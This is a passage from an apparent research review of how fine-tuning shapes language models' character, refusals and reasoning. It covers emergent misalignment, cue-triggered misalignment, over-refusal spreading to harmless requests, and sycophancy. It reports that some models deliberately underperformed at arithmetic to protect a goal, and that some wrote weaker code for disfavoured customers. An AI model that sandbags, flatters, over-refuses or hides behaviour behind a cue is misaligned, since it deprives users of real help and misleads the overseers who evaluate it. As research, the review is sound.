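Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that fine-tuning changed models' behaviour more on some topics than on others, whereas we would expect about the same change on any topic if a model adopted a new character completely. They fine-tuned six open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations, and asked each resulting model 822 questions that it could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close the original model's internal activity on each question was to its average activity on the training prompts.

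Answers tended to be less harmful the further the question was from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Models that the researchers simply instructed to be evil showed no such pattern on average. When the researchers changed the format of the training data but kept the content, rewriting bad advice as code or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average.

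Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data, and that describing it as an evil persona is misleading. If character changes caused by refusal rules generalize the same way, they should be strongest on requests that resemble the refused ones and weak on algebra. But the researchers scored only how evil the answers were, and a loss of accuracy might spread differently.

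Two other studies suggest that the new character is less stable than the word "character" implies. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but the researchers traced most of this effect to a difference in response length between the datasets. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes models that behaved harmfully across many topics but didn't identify themselves as misaligned. The second finding is weaker evidence against a persona than the first, because a person with a settled bad character might also deny having one.

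### Ability after a change of character

Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE, a benchmark that measures both misalignment and capability. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then scored eight kinds of bad behaviour, from deception to toxic language, on questions outside the training domain. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r′* the rate afterwards, the shift is (*r′* − *r*)/(1 − *r*), so a rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5. Capability is the average score on a school science test, an instruction-following test and GSM8K. Coherence is the share of answers that judges found clear and meaningful. The last two columns give changes in percentage points, averaged over the 13 datasets.

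| Model | Misalignment shift | Capability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The model that misbehaved most also lost the most capability, as the fourth claim predicts, but the rest of the table gives the claim little support. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-4B became misaligned to almost the same degree, but the first gained about a point and the second lost six. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between misalignment and lost capability is only about 0.26. After fine-tuning, far fewer of Qwen3-8B's open-ended answers made sense, yet its test scores rose slightly.

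These averages are fairly coarse. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination once, used 200 GSM8K problems, and switched off the reasoning mode in the models that have one. They also can't rule out that fine-tuning itself caused the two losses.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning can shift the Assistant towards a darker character and also reduce the range of characters a model can portray and how clearly it distinguishes them. This would be a real loss of ability, but it concerns role-play and is little evidence that the model would get worse at tasks such as algebra.

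### Models that contradict themselves

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, came closest to testing whether a model with an inconsistent character reasons badly. They wrote 175 short questions on which a sensible respondent should have a settled position, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into mutually incompatible positions. They measured incoherence by the entropy −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers taking each position. It is zero when all 20 answers are compatible and 0.69 when they split evenly between two positions.

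Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code scored 0.89. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Graham and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models on all 1,319 problems of GSM8K. They trained second versions of three of these models on the same data, with more reasoning written into the answers.

| Fine-tuning data for GPT-4.1 | GSM8K | GSM8K with added reasoning |
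|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | |
| Insecure code | 78 | 93 |
| Gaming a task's stated metric | 74 | 85 |
| Harmless facts that together match Hitler's biography | 95 | 95 |
| Toilet humour | 93 | |
| Left-leaning economics | 94 | |
| Right-leaning economics | 95 | |

An unstable character and poor reasoning seem to go together in some of these models but not in others. The two models that lost the most in mathematics were also the two most incoherent. But adding reasoning to the insecure-code version brought its GSM8K score back to within a point of the original model's, while its incoherence fell by only 0.27, to about 0.62, which is still ten times the average for ordinary models. The model trained on Hitler's biography was also incoherent, though its mathematics was intact. It was as likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who it was itself.

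A model can contradict itself about its identity and values and still solve grade-school math problems. The losses may have come from the form of the training answers. The original insecure-code examples gave the code directly, and a model that learns to answer without working through the problem will do worse on problems that need several steps. Naseh and colleagues saw the same habit spread from censored answers that lacked reasoning to other answers. However, GSM8K is too easy to settle the question for strong models, and a harder test such as AIME could reveal a loss that GSM8K misses.

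The training data also differed from an inconsistent rule, because each dataset taught one kind of behaviour throughout and the contradictions appeared only in the finished model. When the researchers mixed the economics data with an equal amount of ordinary data, coherence returned to normal. The experiment therefore tests whether an inconsistent model reasons badly, but not whether inconsistent rules would produce such a model.

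### Warmth and accuracy

Developers also change a model's character on purpose. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations and rewrote the assistant's replies to sound warmer while keeping the content. They fine-tuned five models on these conversations, then asked the models factual and medical questions with known answers.

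The warm models were wrong more often than the originals on every task. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and it reached 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the originals.

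Ibrahim and colleagues included the kind of control that many studies of refusal training lack. They fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, terse style. Changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the errors added by warm training. Warm replies were also shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

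On MMLU and GSM8K, the warm models did about as well as the originals, apart from an 8.6-point drop on MMLU in the smallest model. This is good evidence that training for a character can make a model less reliable in conversation while its reasoning scores stay the same. The researchers think that warmth changed how the models weigh accuracy against other aims in open-ended answers. A refusal rule that taught self-protection could have a similar effect. For instance, a model might become vague or misleading about medicines without any drop in its mathematics scores.

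### Training that removes refusals

If a model infers something about its character from refusal rules, it should also do so from a rule against refusing. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examines models that developers have trained to comply with every request, mostly for use in safety research. Several of these models had unintended traits. Some gave misaligned answers to harmless questions, many went along with users' delusions, and some complied with a request and then expressed regret when asked about it. Many of the same problems appeared when the researchers trained models this way themselves, but not when they trained models on an equal amount of harmless data.

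"Never refuse" is a consistent rule, so inconsistency can't have caused these effects. They fit the idea that models draw broader conclusions from what they are trained to do. Giving the models a fuller description of their intended character reduced most of the problems, as expected if the second claim is true, but many of these models still validated delusions.

The researchers included mathematics problems in the training to preserve general ability, so the results can't show how the rule alone affects reasoning. They do suggest another way character can affect a score, because some of the models deliberately did badly at simple arithmetic when they had information that a high score would interfere with a goal.

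### From an inconsistent rule to an inconsistent reasoner

The third claim is plausible for some rules and doubtful for others. A pharmacist whose employer forbids any mention of ibuprofen doses may follow the rule, think it silly and still be excellent at arithmetic. Text written by people contains many such characters, so an arbitrary rule gives a model no strong evidence that the character is stupid or careless. Insecure code is stronger evidence because people who write it often make other mistakes. Contradictory labels might suggest one erratic person, but they might equally suggest several people with different opinions, which is often how the labels arose.

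Even a model that inferred a worse character might only become more cautious or evasive. This is the more natural reading of the constitution's example, in which the model learns to protect itself. Such an assistant would send people to a doctor too readily and avoid committing itself, but it would have no reason to make mistakes in mathematics. Son and colleagues' Llama model fits this reading, since safety-first training made it refuse far more often without making its trivia answers less accurate.

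Greater caution isn't inevitable either. *SpecAlign* (2026) describes training a model on pairs of very similar responses so that it learns exactly where the rules in a written specification apply. Its results indicate the models followed the rules more closely without becoming broadly more conservative or less capable. Most of those rules, which came from published specifications, have reasons behind them, so the finding may not carry over to an arbitrary rule, such as one that treats ibuprofen differently from paracetamol.

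An experiment could distinguish an evasive model from an inconsistent reasoner by posing the same mathematics problems many times. An evasive model would decline more problems or give fewer definite answers, but its accuracy on the rest would stay about the same. An inconsistent reasoner would attempt the problems and reach different answers on different attempts. Consistency training, which rewards a model for giving consistent answers, should help the inconsistent reasoner more than the evasive model. Graham and colleagues' measure of incoherence would need little change for this experiment, since mathematical answers are easier to sort into groups than opinions.

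It is harder to tell whether a model has lost an ability or stopped using it when the model writes out its reasoning. A model that has learned to be evasive may cut its working short or hedge at each step, and then give a wrong answer to a hard problem it could have solved. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to compare the length and content of its working before and after training.

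## Whether rules stay confined to the cases they were taught on

If a model stores the ibuprofen rule as an exception, the rule should affect only requests about ibuprofen. If the model infers from the rule what kind of character it has, or if refusal training changes weights that other tasks depend on, the training should affect other requests too. A model may also behave normally on most requests but badly on those that resemble its training data, in which case a standard mathematics test would not detect the problem.

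### Learning a behaviour and learning its limits

A model can learn an action without learning which cases it applies to. If the fine-tuning data contains only a hundred refused questions about ibuprofen, it teaches the model how to refuse, but nothing in it shows that questions about paracetamol should be treated differently.

In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) separately measured how often a model applies a new behaviour where it should (acquisition) and how often it withholds the behaviour where it shouldn't apply (boundedness). They taught Llama-3.1-8B 25 small rules of conduct, such as asking for the recipient when a user wants an email written but names nobody. The model had to reply with a label for the right action, or with "no policy" if the rule didn't apply, as when the user asks for a thank-you email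 to Maya. They also taught it 25 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and checked whether it wrongly accepted a different city as the capital.

They used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each number of training examples.

| Examples per rule or fact | Rule applied | Rule withheld | Fact recalled | Fact withheld |
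|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 |
| 1 | 83.2 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 83.3 |
| 2 | 96.0 | 0.0 | 32.4 | 29.3 |
| 4 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 30.7 |
| 8 | 97.2 | 77.3 | 88.8 | 30.7 |
| 12 | 90.8 | 94.7 | 90.4 | 31.3 |

With two examples per rule, the model applied the rules almost perfectly but never withheld them when they didn't apply. It became good at withholding them only with many more examples. The zero scores for withholding overstate the problem, though, because the untrained model also scored zero and had no rule to over-apply. Scoring above zero required producing the "no policy" label, which the model first had to learn.

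The facts avoid this difficulty because the right answer to a question about the wrong city is an ordinary "no". The untrained model did well because it had not learned a fact it could over-apply. After training, it correctly avoided applying the fact only about 30% of the time. Increasing the number of examples from two to twelve made no difference, so more data doesn't always teach a model the limits of what it has learned.

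Ramnauth and Scassellati then trained one quarter of the layers at a time, with ten examples per rule. Training the late layers gave 93.1% acquisition but only 64.2% boundedness. Training the middle layers gave 88.0% acquisition and 85.8% boundedness, and training all layers gave 94.0% and 89.6%. The middle layers' advantage in boundedness appeared in all five models tested. A developer who teaches refusals by adjusting only the last layers may therefore get a model that refuses reliably but too broadly. The experiment included no unrelated benchmarks, so it can't show whether a better-bounded rule also does less harm to a model's ability to do algebra.

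A simplified calculation suggests why a model might learn an action before its limits. Suppose the score for refusing, z, is a weighted sum of a request's features, and each request's list of features has length one. Training on an ibuprofen refusal and a paracetamol answer then changes the score of any request x by

Δz(x) = η[(1 − q₁) cos(x, ibuprofen) − q₂ cos(x, paracetamol)]

where η is the step size, and q₁ and q₂ are the model's current probabilities of refusing the ibuprofen and paracetamol questions. Let the cosine similarity be 0.9 between the two painkiller questions, and 0.1 between each of them and an algebra problem. The table gives the changes in units of η.

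| Current behaviour | Ibuprofen | Paracetamol | Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses both painkillers 5% of the time | +0.905 | +0.805 | +0.09 |
| Refuses both painkillers 50% of the time | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

At first, refusal spreads to paracetamol almost as fast as the model learns it for ibuprofen. The two refusal scores separate clearly only after the model has begun to refuse both questions, and the ibuprofen score then rises at about an eighteenth of its initial speed. Training separates the scores only because it includes answers to the paracetamol question. It also slightly raises the refusal score for the algebra problem, until the effects of the two painkiller examples cancel out. Real networks can separate the two questions faster than this because they also change their features as they learn.

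Over-refusal commonly results when a model learns to refuse without learning when it should answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question that resembles a violent one. Examples of when not to refuse can help a great deal, as they did for Son and colleagues' Llama model when safety data that included answers to harmless requests came last in training.

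### Rules that attach to the wrong feature

Even a sensible rule can spread to cases it wasn't meant for if its examples share an accidental feature. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. About 11,000 of its training prompts teach it to push back when a user is wrong. Some 250 of these ask about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers reject the premise.

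The trained model also rejected true premises when they appeared in the same format. When a user asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not invented it. The developers wanted the model to contradict false claims, but it had learned to contradict questions phrased in a certain way.

To check the cause, Murray and colleagues trained versions with different numbers of these examples. Removing rejections of false claims, or adding correct answers about real inventions, made the model reject fewer true claims. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so the developers could have taught the model the rule's limits without losing the rule. Leaving out the rest of the 11,000 prompts also made the model less inclined to contradict users, which suggests that several sets of examples contributed to the habit.

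Another of their findings closely resembles the ibuprofen rule. Tülu 3's training data contains several refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and the trained model refused a range of harmless questions about that phone. Murray and colleagues think the examples were meant to protect confidential information, but the model learned an arbitrary rule about a product name that nobody had intended to teach it.

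The same process can lower a reasoning score. Some of Tülu 3's training tasks involve extracting information from a passage, with headings such as "Context:" and one-word answers. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logical reasoning questions in this style without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model with different training data, was hardly affected, so the new style hadn't simply made the questions harder.

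The researchers found a similar effect in mathematics. One of Tülu 3's training sets often pairs problems written in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, with solutions that use a software package for algebra. The model can't run that software. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary problems, the model used the package about 50% more often, frequently made up the output, and got more answers wrong. Reinforcement learning on mathematics did not remove this behavior.

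These two losses show that fine-tuning can make a model reason worse when it encounters a cue unrelated to the problem's difficulty, although neither involves refusals or contradictory labels. If a refusal rule taught a model to answer briefly whenever ibuprofen came up, its answers to arithmetic problems about ibuprofen tablets could get worse in the same way.

A model may also keep a skill and still give the wrong verdict. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Murray and colleagues tested many wordings of a similar question, 20 times each. The model rejected "Is 2+5=7?" every time but never rejected "Is it true that 2+5=7?" It could clearly add, so a habit of contradicting users probably caused the error. Anthropic hasn't published the training data, so nobody outside the company can trace the habit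 to particular examples as the researchers did for Tülu 3.

### Good conduct in the wrong setting

Advice that is acceptable in the training setting can also be harmful in another. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on 1,000 examples of acceptable advice, then tested them in settings where the same advice would be harmful. Models trained to recommend selecting farm animals by sex were asked about fairness between men and women at work. Others were trained to recommend keeping and sharing research data, then asked about the private data of an app's users. A third group was trained on factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs, then asked about people's safety.

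An AI judge rated the answers. The ranges cover the four models, and the figures are percentages of misaligned answers.

| Tested on | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4 | 29.2–51.1 |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4 | 11.9–31.2 |
| Physical safety | 6.3–25.8 | 17.0–31.4 |

The changes were mostly confined to the setting that matched the training. Rates of misaligned answers on a standard set of questions for emergent misalignment never exceeded 2%, and two sets of harmless requests also showed little change. The internal patterns linked to bad answers had cosine similarities near 0 across the three settings, whereas earlier research on emergent misalignment found similarities above 0.8 between patterns from different datasets. These models therefore seem to have learned separate behaviors rather than a general tendency to behave badly.

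Bakman and colleagues' explanation resembles the calculation about painkillers. The original models represented the training and test questions in much the same way, so fine-tuning changed both similarly. When the researchers made the models represent the two kinds of question less similarly during training, misalignment fell substantially in most cases. This also made the training examples harder to learn (the final loss was 1.32 instead of 0.94), which may account for some of the improvement.

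The researchers had written the test questions to match the training questions closely, so the high rates show what can happen rather than what usually does. Rewording the privacy questions lowered the rates but left them well above those of the original models. The researchers also tested existing data, picking 391 questions from the public dataset Dolly that ask for a choice between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these discriminated between groups of job applicants more than models trained on 391 random Dolly questions did.

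Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF didn't reliably reduce the privacy problem, while 50 examples of good advice about private data brought its rate down to about the original level. A developer who wants to limit a refusal rule may likewise get more from a few answers about paracetamol than from thousands of ordinary conversations. But the developer would need to know in advance where the rule is likely to spread.

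### Bad conduct that appears only with a cue

Ordinary examples in the training data should limit how far a bad behavior spreads, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that they can also hide it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 20% fish recipes containing a poisonous ingredient and 80% safe recipes without fish.

The researchers asked the model eight general questions, each in an ordinary version and one about fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. But when a user mentioned feeling bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, as were 4.3% of its answers to a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry.

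The result partly supports two rival views. As the exception view predicts, the model behaved badly only around one topic, fish. But it had seen poisoned recipes in training and went on to give bad advice about work and leisure when fish came up, so it learned something much broader than the examples. This is closer to a general character that appears only around certain topics than to an isolated exception.

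A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles a coding task. The figures are percentages of misaligned answers.

| Model | No cue, up to 90% insecure code | Cue, 20% insecure code | Cue, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 | 43.3 |

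Even a model trained mostly on insecure code looked almost normal when the cue was absent, but a model whose training data was 80% harmless misbehaved in more than 20% of its answers when the cue was present.

Training on the harmless conversations afterwards worked better. After training on 10,000 of them, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time when the cue was present, though this was still about ten times the rate without the cue. A developer who adds ordinary data after a badly designed rule may therefore remove most of the damage but leave some that standard tests don't detect.

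Giving a reason for the behaviour had a mixed effect. In one dataset, users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, which makes writing it acceptable. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data answered ordinary questions normally, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that presented this as a game. When test prompts included the same instruction, 6.3% of its answers to other questions were misaligned if the training data left out the reasoning, and 3.1% if the data included it. These findings give some support to the idea that a refusal rule affects other cases less when it comes with a reason.

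Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on fairly small datasets, and their examples were openly harmful, unlike an ibuprofen refusal. They also didn't test mathematics with the cue present. The TruthfulQA result shows only that the fish-recipe model performed normally on prompts unrelated to fish.

### Political topics and insecure code

Chinese developers have taught models to avoid topics that are sensitive in China, and other people later looked for side effects. In conversation, the restriction seems well confined to those topics. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that DeepSeek refused 30.9% of requests about them, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from those of other models on 100 questions about topics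 sensitive in China, but not on 100 about sensitive topics in US politics. A copy of R1 hosted by Amazon didn't differ even on the Chinese topics, so part of the effect may depend on how a company runs the model.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tests whether these topics also affect programming. The security company ran R1's published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not have affected the results. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer that were irrelevant to the tasks, and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model.

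The share of R1's answers that contained severe vulnerabilities rose from 19% when the prompt didn't say what the code was for to 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds to almost 50%.

Each description covers only 250 answers. If these were independent, and the 19% also came from 250 answers, a rise of 8.2 points would be about 2.2 standard errors. In 120 such comparisons, chance alone would produce a rise that large once or twice. CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for several descriptions, including mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), and this pattern is harder to explain by chance than the Tibet figure alone.

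An AI judge scored the code from 1 to 5 for vulnerability. On 85 answers that a person had also scored, it correctly identified vulnerable code 91% of the time. Random scoring errors tend to shrink differences between groups, so they are unlikely to have created this one. But a bias toward scoring code as more vulnerable when it mentioned Tibet could have created it.

CrowdStrike conjectures that political training may have led R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, which then affected the code it wrote. It thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. If the conjecture is right, this would be a form of emergent misalignment that appears only in response to a cue. But R1 may just as easily have picked up the association from its pretraining data.

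The refusals are easier to interpret. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. In the refused cases CrowdStrike examined, the model's reasoning contained a detailed plan for the task, often with pieces of code, but its answer was a one-line refusal. This resembles the late override in Du and colleagues' addition network. The planning seems to have been sound, but a benchmark that scored only final answers would count these cases as failures to write code.

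Others have had mixed success in reproducing the effect on code quality. The forum user gersonkroiz describes several failed attempts in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. In one, the judge rated 85% of R1's code vulnerable with no political cue, which left little room for an increase. In another, which used 282 tasks from an existing security benchmark and a program that checks code against fixed rules, two of CrowdStrike's cues made no noticeable difference. The team had no background in security and had to guess at details that CrowdStrike had left out, so its results weaken the finding but don't refute it.

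Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports a related effect in newer models. Three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, while the American model did not. All four Chinese models refused to build software on topics sensitive in Beijing but carried out identical tasks about Russia. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, Qwen3-Coder had the largest increase in vulnerabilities, about 130%, while Kimi K2.5 produced the most secure code of any model, including the American one. Booz Allen is a US government contractor with an interest in the subject, and its evidence doesn't establish that anyone intended the flaws.

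Only one test removed the suspected cause, the model's political alignment. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service for different customers, then tried to hack the finished apps. Apps for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. After Hirundo changed the model's weights to remove that alignment, the gap disappeared, and the model built working apps for ten other tasks as often as before.

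This is what one would expect if the political training caused the gap. But Hirundo sells the procedure, and each comparison uses only 190 apps per customer. If half of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable, a 19% increase would be 9.5 points, slightly less than two standard errors. A gap of that size could appear by chance in one model and not in the other.

These tests make it plausible that a model restricted on some topics can write worse code when those topics come up. Headlines have overstated the evidence, and all of it concerns a political line that the developers applied fairly consistently, so it can't show what an inconsistent rule would do.

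### What a general benchmark would miss

If a share f of a test's questions contain a cue, and accuracy on those questions falls by d points, the overall score falls by f × d points. Suppose a model solves 70% of problems normally but 56% when a cue is present, a drop of 14 points. If one question in a hundred contains the cue, the overall score falls by 0.14 points, which is less than one problem on MATH-500. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 1.7 million questions for each version of the model. If every question contained the cue, about 180 would be enough.

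Benchmarks such as AIME and GPQA contain almost nothing about Tibet, Falun Gong or painkiller doses. The unchanged scores of R1-1776, Perplexity's uncensored version of R1, therefore don't rule out a loss that appears only when a political topic comes up.

A better test would add the cue to existing problems, as Murray and colleagues did with formatting. For the ibuprofen rule, a researcher could take several hundred word problems from GSM8K and rewrite each to be about ibuprofen tablets, paracetamol tablets or pencils, keeping the numbers the same. The researcher would count refusals separately from wrong answers. Running the same problems on a copy of the model without the rule would show whether the wording made them harder.

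This works only if someone knows the cue, and Dubiński and colleagues found that cues can be hard to guess. They trained models on examples in which the assistant answered as Hitler, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The instruction was meant to keep the persona from appearing elsewhere, but some of the models later claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

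A tester checking a written rule about ibuprofen would naturally start with the drug's name. The tester has much less information about a hidden-basis rule, because the cue might be one website's way of phrasing questions, which neither the developer nor the annotator would know to look for.

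## Whether inconsistency itself causes the loss

The refusal data that did the most damage to reasoning contained no contradictions. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful request with the same one-sentence thought and a short refusal, so a model can fit the data perfectly by always refusing. Huang and colleagues' model still lost 31 points after training on it. A loss therefore doesn't require inconsistency, though inconsistency could still make one larger.

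Testing whether inconsistency itself causes the loss would require training copies of a model on refusals that differ only in how consistent they are, then testing the copies on mathematics. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Kumar and colleagues came close. They trained three models with DPO, repeated each run three times and measured MMLU scores, but they used only their filtered preference pairs. A second set of runs on equally many unfiltered pairs would have shown whether the bad labels lowered MMLU scores. Most of the pairs they removed were uninformative rather than contradictory, though, so even that comparison would not have isolated the effect of inconsistency.

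Without a test like this, a comparison between an inconsistent dataset and a consistent one is hard to interpret, because the two usually also differ in who wrote the refusals, how long they are and how the developer trained on them. Some of these differences have changed mathematics scores by tens of points.

### The source and form of the refusals

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes an experiment that changed how refusals were written without changing what the model refused. The researchers had s1.1-7B reword the reasoning and answer in each training example, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the reworded examples. They kept the original text wherever the rewording ran past 5,000 tokens or turned into commentary on the task.

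In the table, reasoning is the average score on GPQA, MATH-500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Safety is the average share of safe responses on three tests. The last column shows how often the model trained on the original text answered harmless requests that look dangerous. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten text | Harmless look-alikes answered |
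|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | | 38.3 | | 100.0 |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 | 49.8 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 | 49.2 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 81.2 |

Rewriting DirectRefusal recovered 30 of the 39 lost points, and the model still refused almost everything it should. The refusal rule was the same in both versions, so it can't explain those 30 points. Learning to refuse might have caused the loss of the other nine, or the rewriting might have left in some of the features that lowered the score.

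The researchers attribute the damage to text unlike the model's own. They found that the more a model's scores had fallen, the less its answers to MATH-500 resembled those of the original model. This is weak support, because a model that has become worse at mathematics will write different answers whatever the cause. Rewriting also replaces one stock thought with many different ones, which are probably longer, so variety or length could matter as much as familiarity.

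Over-refusal doesn't explain the pattern either. R1-ACT includes examples in which the model judges a request to be harmless, and the model trained on it answered far more of the harmless look-alikes than the one trained on STAR-1. But the R1-ACT model lost 37 points on reasoning, while the STAR-1 model lost 17.

Some of the lost points may come from missing answers. After training on R1-ACT, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, less than half of what random guessing among ten options would score. Many of its answers must have been missing or unreadable, perhaps because it reached the 5,000-token limit before finishing. On GPQA, which has four options, the models trained on the original R1-ACT and DirectRefusal scored about 25%, no better than guessing.

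The researchers also trained a copy with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, on the rewritten DirectRefusal data. Safety rose to 98.7% and reasoning to 59.2%, so this copy learned to refuse without a measurable loss in reasoning. They report a QLoRA run on the original text too, but its three main safety scores are identical to the untrained model's. Either the model learned nothing from that run or the figures are wrong, so we can't use the run to tell how much of the benefit came from rewriting.

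A habit of skipping the reasoning could also lower scores, as it seemed to in Graham and colleagues' insecure-code model. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* that refusal training can create this habit. When they trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning on harmful prompts alone and rewarded only safe answers, the reward soon approached its maximum and the average response shrank to about 350 tokens. The model then declined to explain how to shoot a goal in football. When some of the earlier supervised examples had empty reasoning, the model learned to leave out its reasoning altogether. Adding harmless prompts, with a reward for helpful answers, made the reasoning longer again. The reward for safety was consistent throughout, so a model can learn to skip its reasoning even when its training contains no contradictions.

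### Stock refusals and reasons

A refusal often combines a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", with a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the two parts separately. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only whether the responses to the harmful requests contained the stock sentence, the reason, or both.

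| Response to harmful requests | Look-alikes answered, Llama | Look-alikes answered, Mistral | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, Mistral | MMLU, Llama | MMLU, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence only | 46 | 55 | 56.0 | 31.2 | 50.7 | 43.6 |
| Reason only | 65 | 76 | 57.0 | 35.4 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Both | 40 | 52 | 56.6 | 32.1 | 52.3 | 46.6 |

Dropping the stock sentence made both models much more willing to answer harmless requests. Kim and Kim describe the differences in general ability as negligible, and the averages over six tests differ by less than one point for Llama and 1.5 for Mistral. MMLU scores changed more, by six or seven points. The test has about 14,000 questions, so the choice of questions can't explain a gap that large. But giving only a reason produced Llama's lowest score and Mistral's highest, so the reason is unlikely to be the cause. Differences between training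 runs, or in how the models formatted their answers, are more plausible causes.

The comparison has no version without harmful requests, so it doesn't show the refusals' total effect on reasoning. It does show that over-refusal can change by 25 points while reasoning stays about the same. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* similarly reports that over-refusal appeared early in safety fine-tuning while general ability held up. A study of inconsistent rules should measure over-refusal and reasoning separately.

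Kim and Kim also tested something resembling an arbitrary rule. They started from the version with reasons only and added the stock sentence to the responses whose request contained a chosen word, about 51 of the 256. They trained a separate model for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". All the requests were harmful, so the danger didn't explain why only some responses began with the stock sentence.

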